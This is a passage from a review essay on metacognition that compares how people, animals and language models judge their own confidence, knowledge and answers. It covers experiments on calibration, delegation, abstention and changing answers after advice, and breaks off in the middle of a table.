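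*Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* cites earlier work by the same researchers in which some features of a stimulus accounted for people's choices and different ones accounted for the quality of their confidence ratings. This also suggests that choices and confidence draw on partly separate information. If so, people may sometimes judge their answers better than the accuracy of those answers would predict, with a meta-*d*′ above *d*′. Fleming and Daw say they routinely see such values.

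Researchers often test for metacognition by looking for an "X-pattern", in which confidence in right answers rises as questions get easier while confidence in wrong answers falls. This test doesn't help to decide between the three accounts, because the pattern can arise under any of them.

A language model whose confidence depended only on the probability it gave its answer would fit the first-order account. It could have a high AUROC without representing anything about itself. Cacioli accepts this, and counts any internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones as monitoring, whether or not a separate second-order system produces it.

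### People and chatbots on the same questions

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues ran five studies between late 2023 and March 2025, comparing people recruited online with the free versions of popular chatbots. Participants predicted the results of American football games in the first study (502 people) and the winners of nine Oscars in the second (106 people). In the third, 164 people named quick sketches, as in Pictionary. The last two studies had 110 people each and used two-option questions, the fourth on trivia that was hard to look up and the fifth on unpublished facts about a university. The chatbots did each task between 9 and 100 times. The table gives the AUROC for each group's pooled ratings.

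| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football games | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Oscars | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Sketches | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Trivia | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| University facts | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Cash and colleagues also calculated an AUROC for each person and each run of a chatbot, which gave them 28 comparisons. The chatbots did better than people in 10, about as well in 14 and worse in 4.

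Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*. They asked 87 people general-knowledge questions about Japan and ran GPT-4 on the same questions 87 times. There were 20 questions in each of three formats. A subject might have to name Japan's largest lake, pick it from four names, or say whether it is Lake Biwa. GPT-4 was more accurate than people in every format, but its average AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 for people.

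| Format | People: accuracy | GPT-4: accuracy | People: AUROC | GPT-4: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 73% | 87% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Four options | 73% | 88% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Open-ended | 52% | 78% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The four-option questions account for most of this gap, and the differences in the other two formats were not statistically significant. An AUROC below 0.5 means GPT-4 was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. On the four-option questions, its average confidence was 99 per cent when it was wrong and 96 per cent when right.

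This result rests on limited evidence. GPT-4 got only two or three of the 20 four-option questions wrong in a typical run, and its accuracy barely varied between runs, so it may have made the same few mistakes each time. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs of one chatbot are not independent as different people are. Yoshizawa and colleagues also used a measure like Cacioli's, which adjusts for accuracy. On that measure, people did better on the four-option and open-ended questions, but GPT-4 did better on the two-option ones. People's advantage therefore doesn't come only from using the AUROC, but it does depend on the question format.

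The two sets of results differ mainly for people, whose AUROC was 0.76 in Japan and 0.50 on Cash and colleagues' trivia. The questions probably explain much of this gap. The Americans got 52 per cent of the trivia right, barely better than chance, so they had almost no knowledge for their confidence to reflect. Claude Sonnet got 73 per cent right, and its higher AUROC may only reflect its higher accuracy. Gemini doesn't fit this explanation, since it got 45 per cent right and still had an AUROC of 0.62. But there were only 22 questions, so its AUROC could depend heavily on which ones it happened to get right.

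Pooling also puts people at a disadvantage because it treats cautious and bold people as though they used the rating scale in the same way, while a hundred runs of one chatbot are much more alike. On the university questions, people matched Sonnet and Haiku when Cash and colleagues pooled the ratings, but beat both by 0.57 to 0.53 when the researchers scored each person and run separately. These individual scores are noisy, though, because each participant gave between 9 and 30 ratings, and Rahnev recommends at least 100 per person for studying individual differences.

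Neither study included an outside predictor, so a high AUROC in either could come from surface cues. In the sketching study, ChatGPT's confidence across words correlated with people's at 0.88. Both may have relied on how hard each object is to draw, which an outside predictor could also use without knowing anything about the mind of whoever it was predicting.

### Learning from having done the task

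In the last three studies, Cash and colleagues asked subjects to estimate their total score after a few practice questions, and again when they had finished. If people notice how a task is going, their later estimate should be closer to their actual score. The table gives the average difference between estimated and actual scores, before and after the task.

| Subject | Sketches (out of 20) | Trivia (out of 22) | University facts (out of 30) |
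|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

Gemini named fewer than one sketch correctly on average, but afterwards estimated that it had named more than 14. ChatGPT also became worse at estimating its score on the sketches. Cash and colleagues conclude that chatbots, unlike people, largely do not learn from doing a task. They suggest that people can draw on experiences that chatbots lack, such as how easily an answer came to mind.

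The evidence for this contrast is mixed. People improved clearly on the sketches but only marginally on the university questions. On the trivia, they lost so much confidence that they estimated a score below what guessing would give. Haiku improved both times and Sonnet once. ChatGPT and Gemini never improved, even though a chatbot normally has its earlier answers and ratings in its context. A chatbot that just added up its own overconfident ratings would also fail to improve.

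### Predicting what one will remember

Judgements of learning are related ratings in which a person studies some material and predicts how well she will remember it. A later test shows whether she was right. In *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, Huff and Ulakci (2025) gave 78 people sentences that are easy to misread, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Each came after a sentence that either fitted it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or didn't ("Bill likes to play golf"). They rated how memorable the second sentence was from 1 to 10, then tried to recognise the 22 sentences they had read among 22 new ones. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o rated the same sentences 100 times each.

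Huff and Ulakci then estimated how strongly each set of ratings predicted people's recognition of the sentences. In fitting contexts, the slope was 0.167 for people's own ratings, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.316. The models' slopes were between 0.013 and 0.045, and all their intervals included zero. The results in unfitting contexts were similar, with a slope of 0.104 for people's own ratings and at most 0.044 for any model's.

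Huff and Ulakci conclude that this kind of monitoring is uniquely human, but their experiment doesn't test whether models can monitor themselves. The participants predicted their own memory, while the models predicted the memory of strangers, an asymmetry Huff and Ulakci concede. In effect the models were outside predictors, as Ben was for Ada, and the prompt didn't mention a memory test. The result is better evidence about people, who may have known something about their own reading that a stranger couldn't. That evidence is still modest, because the confidence intervals for people and models overlap a good deal.

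### Newer models

Cash and colleagues saw little sign that newer chatbots were better at judging their answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) suggests that some have since improved. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and both calibration and sensitivity lower the score. Ada would get 0.21 and Clara 0.115.

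Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.251, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.183 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.145, where lower is better. Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5 even though its accuracy was slightly lower, at 69 per cent compared with 71. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, while a human tester scored 0.105. The human had the lowest calibration error, but one person answering 200 questions is weak evidence about people in general.

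A model may judge its answers well on one set of questions and poorly on another. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) tested eight models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on one confidence task and the worst on another. It answered 472 when asked how many subway stations New York has, and gave a confidence of 10 out of 100. On a set of twelve factual questions, it gave a confidence of 100 eleven times and 95 once, whether or not it was right. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the design of the rating scale also affects the confidence that models state.

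Sensitivity is also hard to measure when a model makes few mistakes. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano both got 94 per cent of 108 diagnostic questions right, with AUROCs of 0.919 and 0.873. GPT-4.1 mini got 96 per cent right but had an AUROC of 0.786. The first two models each gave about six wrong answers and GPT-4.1 mini gave about four, so one additional confident mistake could change the ranking. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 but reported no AUROC for it, and an AUROC cannot be calculated for a model that makes no mistakes.

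## Acting on self-knowledge without reporting it

Someone who knows when she is likely to be wrong can act on that knowledge, for example by leaving hard questions to somebody else. Researchers can therefore look for a self-model in what a subject does, without asking for a rating. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that this kind of test is especially important for language models, because they can produce a convincing self-report without having the self-knowledge it describes. Ackerman took the idea from experiments on animals, which can't give self-reports.

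### Animals that decline a test

In experiments by the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues, a macaque might judge which of two lines is longer. It gets a reward if it is right and a dull wait before the next trial if it is wrong. It can also touch a third symbol to skip straight to the next trial. Most macaques touch this symbol more often as the lines get closer in length. According to *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, monkeys can decline exactly the trials they are most likely to get wrong. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* describes a dolphin that was more likely to choose the opt-out lever the longer he wavered between the other two.

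The problem with lines is that a monkey could rely on a surface cue, learning to touch the third symbol whenever the lines look nearly equal.

Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment used memory instead. A macaque saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick the same picture in a test. On some trials it could decline the test and take a less preferred food. According to *Are There Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox, the monkeys remembered less after long delays and declined more tests, but they stayed accurate at long delays when they could decline. The last result is important because a monkey responding only to the length of the delay would accept and decline tests at random within each delay, so the option to decline wouldn't improve its accuracy at that delay. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, adds that in later tests monkeys also tended to decline when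 the experimenter had shown them no picture to remember.

### Carruthers's reply

Researchers had mostly argued over whether the animals were reacting to cues by habit or monitoring their own uncertainty. In *Monitoring without metacognition*, Carruthers (2004) proposed a third possibility, that the animals think about their situation but not about their own minds. Carruthers and Williams (2019) develop the argument in *Comparative Metacognition*. In their account, a monkey looking at two nearly equal lines expects that either choice will probably lead to a time-out, dislikes that prospect and so prefers the third symbol. The monkey is estimating a risk in the world and doesn't need to represent that it is unsure.

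The reply to Hampton is similar. A monkey that still has the picture in mind expects to succeed and takes the test, while a monkey that has lost the picture doesn't. This requires the monkey to have a memory, but not to know that it has one. Carruthers and Williams insist that a metacognitive process must be about another mental process, not just control it. They point out that attention controls perception, yet nobody thinks attention is metacognition.

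Capuchin monkeys at first made no sensible use of the chance to opt out of a test, which some researchers took as a sign that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins might just care less about risk, since a guess between two options succeeds half the time. When experimenters used six options, so that a guess succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, the capuchins began to opt out.

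The other finding comes from Nicholson and colleagues, who gave autistic and non-autistic adults an opt-out task modelled on the animal ones and a task with explicit confidence ratings. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups, and the autistic adults did worse only on the ratings. Carruthers and Williams conclude that the opt-out task doesn't measure metacognition, although they admit that people might have two separate metacognitive abilities. Measurement noise would also pull the correlation towards zero.

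Hampton (2019) still holds that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive", and that some of their metacognition seems to come from introspecting on private mental states. The two sides could agree about what the monkeys do. A monkey's memory is private because an observer who saw only the picture and the delay couldn't tell whether the monkey remembered the picture. Hampton's results are decent evidence that monkeys use private information about what they can do, but much weaker evidence of second-order representation. The experiments on machines have the same limitation.

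In *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) used the animal procedure to test reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and models that process both images and text. The systems learned to tell apart two stimuli of varying similarity, with rewards for right answers and punishments for wrong ones, and the researchers measured how often the systems declined to choose. They found "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their own uncertainty. Carruthers's reply is especially plausible here, because rewards and punishments train an agent to estimate which action brings the best result, and when the stimuli are hard to tell apart, that action is declining. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* proposes a related test that uses signal detection theory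 to measure whether AI systems spontaneously adjust their decisions to uncertainty and risk.

### The Delegate Game

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a language model either answers a hard question itself or passes it to a teammate. Its goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. Before the game starts, the model sees 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate got each one right, so it can work out how good the teammate is.

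Suppose Ada and her teammate would each get 50 of 100 questions right. If Ada delegates at random, the team also gets about 50. If she can tell exactly which questions she would get right, she keeps those 50 and passes the rest to her teammate, who gets about 25 of them right, so the team scores about 75. Her self-knowledge adds about 25 points to the team's score without her having to report it.

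Ackerman tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on graduate-level science questions and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Each model had already answered the same questions without a teammate, as a baseline. A model that can predict which questions it will get right should answer the questions it got right in the baseline and delegate those it got wrong to its teammate.

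It could also do this by delegating whatever looks difficult. Ackerman therefore measured several surface cues, including a question's topic, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. Where possible, Ackerman also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right. A partial correlation then removes what the cues can explain. With one cue, the formula is

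*r* = (*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

Here *a* is the correlation between keeping a question and having got it right, *b* is the correlation between keeping it and the cue, and *c* is the correlation between getting it right and the cue. Suppose the cue is question length and *a* is 0.4. Suppose also that longer questions are both harder and more often delegated, with *b* and *c* each −0.5. The partial correlation is then (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2, so question length accounts for half of the apparent self-knowledge.

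Many models had a partial correlation reliably above zero, but the highest was only 0.3. Few had one reliably above zero on all four sets of questions, and newer models tended to do better.

Getting a question right is a rough guide to confidence, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. For some models Ackerman could also use the entropy of the baseline answer, a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over the options:

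*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Entropy is 1.39 when a model gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent, and 0.17 when it gives one option 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. After Ackerman removed the effect of the cues, the correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The figure of 0.3 therefore understates how well models used their uncertainty, but that uncertainty was often a poor guide to whether they were right.

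Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. For most of the models compared, these ratings followed the surface cues more closely than the delegation decisions did, and followed entropy less closely. This is good support for testing self-knowledge through behavior, since the models' decisions showed more sign of it than their confidence ratings did.

The models didn't use their self-knowledge very well, though. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above that of the better player, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer facts. Some models hardly delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were especially reluctant. Several models delegated more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes volunteered reasons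 for its choices, but these were unreliable. It put its score on the earlier questions at 22 per cent in one reply and 64 per cent in others, even though nobody had told it a score.

Carruthers's objection applies literally to the game. The model chooses among tokens for the possible answers and a token for delegating. If no answer has a high logit, the model may delegate by default, without assessing itself. Ackerman checked this with a version in which the model first says only whether it will answer, and sees the question again later if it chooses to answer. The effect shrank, but most of the selected models still showed it. This rules out a simple competition between tokens, but not a first-order process in which the model's layers work out the likely answers and respond to how strongly they favour one.

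The game also lacks an outside predictor like the one Binder and colleagues used. Ackerman's list of cues doesn't include how often other models got each question right, so a model might succeed by using information about which questions AI systems tend to get wrong.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests a model's knowledge of what it would answer, rather than of whether it can answer, without asking it for a prediction. Ackerman shows the model a question from the baseline test with its old answer removed. He tells the model, truthfully or not, that the old answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To obey, the model has to work out its old answer and avoid it.

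Models often change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the prompt says that the response was "lost in transmission" and asks the model to choose again. If *g* is the rate of changed answers in the game and *n* is the rate under the neutral prompt, the score is

(*g* − *n*) / (1 − *n*)

Suppose a model changes 20 per cent of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50 per cent in the game. The rate rose by 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, so the model's score is 30/80 = 0.375. A model that always avoided its old answer in the game would score 1. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

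A model might also change more answers without any idea of what it said before. Ackerman considered three ways of doing this and looked for signs of each:

| Strategy | What it predicts | What Ackerman found |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | Chance accuracy on questions the model first got wrong | Every model with a raised change rate beat chance |
| Pick something implausible | No preference for the model's original second choice | Most models preferred their second choice, but some didn't clearly do so |
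| Add noise to the decision | Higher entropy than in the baseline test | Several models had higher entropy, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3 |

Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, passed all these checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its reasoning switched off, passed them only on the science questions. The models ranked differently in the Delegate Game, so the two abilities may well be separate.

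In every case, models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure of them. This fits badly with self-simulation, because a model that simulates itself should find it easiest to avoid an answer it was sure of. All the models also changed their answers much less than 75 per cent of the time, which is the rate a model could reach by picking at random from the four options, with no idea which one it had chosen before.

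Ackerman's three checks don't rule out another, simpler explanation. Being told that an answer was wrong might lower the logit of whichever option leads, so that the second choice wins. The model would then be using its own preferences without representing them as its own. If so, a model with similar preferences should avoid the first model's answer about as well as the first model does, but Ackerman didn't test that.

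### Does confidence cause abstention?

A correlation between uncertainty and delegation doesn't show that uncertainty causes the decision to delegate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal link in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

In the first, models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, before the researchers had mentioned abstaining. The researchers measured each model's confidence from its output probabilities, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. GPT-4o answered 63.7 per cent of the questions correctly.

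The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions and got 69.1 per cent of the rest right. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain, and at a confidence of 77 per cent it was about equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any other predictor tested, such as the question's wording or how easily a search of Wikipedia turned up relevant text.

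One of those rival predictors was difficulty, which Kumaran and colleagues measured by running GPT-4o itself 20 times on each question with the options shuffled. This is a stricter control than Ackerman's because it represents what an outsider would know from GPT-4o's record on every question. GPT-4o's confidence on each occasion still predicted its abstentions better than that record did.

For the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues needed access to a model's activations, so they used Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. On 25 of them it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and on the other 25 it preferred its answer only slightly. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the slight-preference average from the strong-preference average. Adding this difference to the model's activations on new questions should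 push it towards high confidence, and subtracting it should push it towards low confidence. Researchers call this technique activation steering.

Gemma abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions without steering. At the strongest settings, steering it towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and steering it towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. The researchers attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26 per cent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

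The steering changed the model's behaviour, but it's less clear that it did so by changing confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups of questions by comparing the model's preference for its answer with its preference for abstaining, so the direction they found may partly be an inclination to pick option 5. The 67 per cent figure has the same weakness, because their measure of shifted confidence includes the change in the probability of option 5, and the model abstains exactly when that probability is the highest. They deliberately used activations from the second phase because they held that a steering direction should come from the setting in which it will be used. But a direction taken from the first phase, when the model couldn't abstain, would have given a cleaner test.

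In the fourth phase, the prompt told models to abstain if their confidence was below some threshold, which varied from 0 to 100 per cent. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, as they should. For GPT-4o, the threshold *T* at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

*T* = 1.80 × *C* − 97.6

where *C* is its confidence in per cent. At a confidence of 80 per cent, *T* is about 46. So a GPT-4o that was 80 per cent confident, and had instructions to answer if it was more than 50 per cent confident, would abstain slightly more often than not. It was following the instruction, though far too cautiously. Gemma barely responded to the original wording, so Kumaran and colleagues tested 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80 per cent of questions at the highest threshold, and the researchers used the one that produced the most abstention there.

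Kumaran and colleagues also looked for evidence against a purely first-order explanation. After the first phase, each model saw its own answer and rated its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models, adding the ratings to the probabilities improved predictions of when the model would abstain. The researchers suggest that the models assess their answers separately from producing them, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order account, but accept that the results don't establish this. Two noisy measurements of a single signal would also each improve the prediction.

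### Asking, telling and passing

A model might also need to know that it lacks information somebody else has. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, tests this with a game about objects in a room. The player and a teammate, B, compete against C and D. In a typical scenario, all four are in the room when C puts an apple in a box. The player then leaves and the others stay. The game master is about to ask the player what is in the box, and a correct answer earns a point. Before that question, the player can ask or tell someone what a container holds, or pass. The player loses half a point for asking or telling and nothing for passing.

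Ackerman scores asking B as correct if the player left the room, because anyone still there could have moved the apple. If the player never left and saw the last change, the correct move is to pass. In other scenarios the game master questions B, and the player has to judge whether B's information is out of date. A player who always makes the same move scores 50 per cent on either task.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people, who were included mainly to show that the game was playable. The people were about equally good at judging their own knowledge and somebody else's. When models had to act without a reasoning trace, those older than GPT-5 failed at everything. The best recent models matched people at judging what others knew, but no model got much above chance at recognising its own ignorance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 98.3 per cent when judging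 what others knew and exactly 50 per cent when judging what they knew themselves.

Two further experiments show that the payoffs aren't the main reason for these failures. The payoffs do favor passing when the apple is more likely than not to still be there, since asking guarantees half a point if B is honest, while passing earns a full point if the apple hasn't moved. In one experiment, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and kept the payoffs the same. In the other, models read the original story and answered yes or no to whether they, or B, knew for certain what the container held. The table gives average scores for models without a reasoning trace, seven in the first two rows and six in the last.

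| Version | Own knowledge | B's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| List of what each player knows | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Yes-or-no question | 61.5% | 95.0% |

The models could choose the right move once they had the list, so they understood the game. They still did badly on the yes-or-no question about themselves, where there were no points to save. However, the list makes the task easier than it should be, because it reminds a player who is out of the room that things can happen while she is away, which the models had overlooked.

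### What the reasoning trace does

With a reasoning trace, several recent models also reached human level in scenarios that depended on their own knowledge. In one scenario like the one with the apple, GPT-5 chose to pass when it had to act at once. When it could reason first, it wrote that the players still in the room could have moved things, and asked B.

The trace might reveal a self-model that the model already has but can't apply in a single step. Or the model might have no such self-model and rely on the trace instead. Ackerman's experiment with the list favours the second explanation. Models without a trace succeeded when given a list of what they knew, and a trace lets a model write much the same list for itself. Everything in that list comes from the scenario and the rules, so an outsider could have written it equally well.

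Ackerman also made some scenarios harder by adding more changes in what the players knew. This lowered models' scores when they judged other players, but didn't affect reasoning models' scores on the task about their own knowledge. Ackerman takes this as only a hint that the reasoning models weren't tracking their own knowledge as the story went along.

Models did better when their reasoning traces used "I" rather than "you", which suggests to Ackerman that the traces do more than trigger memorised responses. But this is only a correlation, and models that used "I" very often tended to keep repeating that they knew the answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly chose to pass in traces of both kinds. In one, it quoted the rule that a player outside the room doesn't hear about changes inside, then concluded that nothing could have changed because it hadn't heard of any changes.

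The evidence best fits a self-model that the model writes out in its reasoning trace for a single decision, using rules that apply to every player. This self-model does represent what the model knows, but building it doesn't require introspection. People may do something similar. A man who leaves his children in the kitchen with a cake can work out that he no longer knows whether any cake is left, and he would reason the same way about his wife if she had left the room instead. If Carruthers is right, much of people's self-knowledge works this way. The people in Ackerman's game could also think before they acted, so the models with a reasoning trace are the fairer comparison.

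An experimenter could test this explanation by editing the trace. If she changed "I can't be sure what is in the box" to "I know what is in the box" and the model then passed, that would show that its decision depends on the written text. She could also give the unedited trace to a model that fails without one and see whether it asks B.

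## Revising a decision when new information arrives

Someone who knows how sure she is of an answer can use that knowledge when another person disagrees with her. She should keep an answer she is nearly certain of unless the other person is very reliable, but easily give up one she guessed. To test whether subjects do this, experimenters give them new information after their first answer and record whether their final answer differs from it.

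### Changes of mind in people

People can change their minds within a fraction of a second. In 2009, Resulaj and colleagues asked people to watch a cloud of moving dots and report its direction by moving a handle to a target about 20 centimetres away, on the left or the right. As *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making* explains, a hand movement is continuous, so the researchers could see someone set off towards one target and then veer towards the other, which a button press would not have shown.

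The dots disappeared when the hand began to move, so people saw nothing new after that. Even so, according to *Metacognition in human decision-making*, they switched from a wrong choice to a right one more often than the reverse. On trials with a change of mind, the dots' motion had tended by chance to favour the first choice early on and the other choice later. The brain takes time to process what the eyes see, so the last of the motion came too late to affect the first choice. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* estimates that this unused evidence amounts to about 300 to 400 milliseconds of motion.

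This fits Fleming and Daw's postdecisional account of confidence and needs hardly any self-model, because the hand movement just tracks the evidence. But late evidence doesn't seem to explain every reversal. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found that people also changed their minds when no new evidence arrived after the first decision. Most of these changes followed slow first responses, which led the researchers to suspect a different mechanism.

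Other experimenters leave the evidence on the screen after the choice. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, patients moved a computer mouse towards one of two targets while the display continued, and reversed direction in about 10 per cent of trials. They were under no time pressure, so the first movement was probably a real decision rather than a hasty guess. A computer model could predict when the reversals happened, as long as it kept accumulating evidence after the first decision. *Changing our minds about changes of mind* (Fleming, 2016) links such reversals to confidence, since a person whose confidence falls low enough may reverse their choice.

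A first judgement can also distort a later one. Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) asked people which of two ways a cloud of dots was moving, then asked them to estimate its exact direction. The first judgement heavily biased the estimate. Stocker and Simoncelli suggest that people treat their first choice as settled and stop considering directions that conflict with it, which keeps their answers consistent and means they don't have to keep every possibility in mind. However, *Dissociating Sensory and Cognitive Biases in Human Perceptual Decision-Making* describes a continuing dispute over whether such biases arise in perception or in later thinking. If they arise in perception, commitment to the first choice has little to do with them.

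In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compare this result to choice-supportive bias, in which choosing an option increases confidence in it. They looked for the same bias in language models.

### A first answer, then advice

In their experiment, a model first answers a question about a city's latitude, such as "Is the latitude of Ban Pa Sak 16.8 or 25.3?" The researchers set the wrong option 50 per cent above or below the right one so that the main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, would get about three quarters of the questions right. They measured its confidence from its adjusted output probabilities, as they did in their later study of abstention.

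A second prompt then describes an adviser, another language model trained on the same data. The prompt gives the adviser's accuracy, from 50 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and states that 50 per cent is chance. The adviser's answer agrees with the model's first answer, disagrees with it or is replaced by "xx". The researchers made up the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy.

The second prompt also either shows the model its first answer or replaces it with "xx". A person would remember her first answer, but a model whose answer is hidden is answering the question afresh, and only the researchers can tell whether its answer has changed. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of advice, accuracy and visibility.

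### How far confidence should move

Because the prompt gives the adviser's accuracy, Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how an ideal observer would respond. Let *c* be the subject's confidence in her first answer and *a* the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, Bayes' theorem gives her new confidence in her first answer:

*c*′ = *c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*]

Suppose Ada is choosing between two options and is 80 per cent confident in her answer, but an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The probability that she is right and the adviser is wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Since one of them must be right, her confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent, and she should keep her answer. If the adviser had agreed, her confidence should have risen to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06),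 or about 90 per cent.

If the adviser is right half the time, the two *a* terms cancel and her confidence stays at 80 per cent, whatever the adviser says. An ideal observer with two options switches only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than her own confidence.

The formula assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the subject's, which is doubtful for two models trained on the same data. But if the models share some mistakes, Ada's confidence in this example should fall by even less.

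### What Gemma did

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. These are averages, and the rates varied widely between kinds of advice. The figure in the table below for a hidden answer without advice is calculated from the others.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
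| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Supporting | near 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

When Gemma could see its earlier answer, it never changed that answer unless the adviser disagreed. Seeing the answer also raised its final confidence in it by 21 percentage points. This choice-supportive bias is an error because the model's own answer isn't new information. Suppose a model that is 80 per cent confident treats its earlier answer as advice from an independent adviser who is right 75 per cent of the time. Its confidence would rise to 92 per cent, although it would be counting much the same evidence twice.

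Gemma made the opposite error when it received advice. With its answer hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average, while supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. If Ada overreacted by a factor of 2.58, her confidence would fall from 80 to about 37 per cent instead of 63, and she would switch to the answer of a less reliable adviser.

The overreaction is easiest to see in how confident Gemma had to be to keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues used 10,000 questions for each level of accuracy to find the initial confidence at which Gemma changed its mind half the time when its answer was hidden.

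| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser no more accurate than a coin toss could therefore overturn most answers that Gemma gave with less than 77 per cent confidence. Gemma changed its answers more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, but merely being told that someone had chosen the other option also influenced it. The shift was abrupt, as Gemma gave up nearly all its answers below the switching point and kept nearly all of those well above it.

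Some of the gap between the ratios for opposing and supporting advice may come from the percentage scale, because someone who is already 80 per cent confident can gain at most 20 points but can lose 80. If Ada counted every piece of advice twice, opposing advice from the 70 per cent adviser would move her 2.2 times as far as it should, and supporting advice 1.5 times as far. Gemma's gap is wider than that, so it probably treats disagreement differently from agreement.

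These results show that Gemma's behaviour depends on its confidence, but not that it knows how confident it is. When its first answer was hidden and it received no advice, its chance of changing its answer fell steadily as its initial confidence rose. A model that just draws a new answer from similar probabilities would show the same pattern, because it repeats a likely answer more often than an unlikely one.

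### Other models and people

The same two errors appeared in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points each model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, with positive numbers for overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
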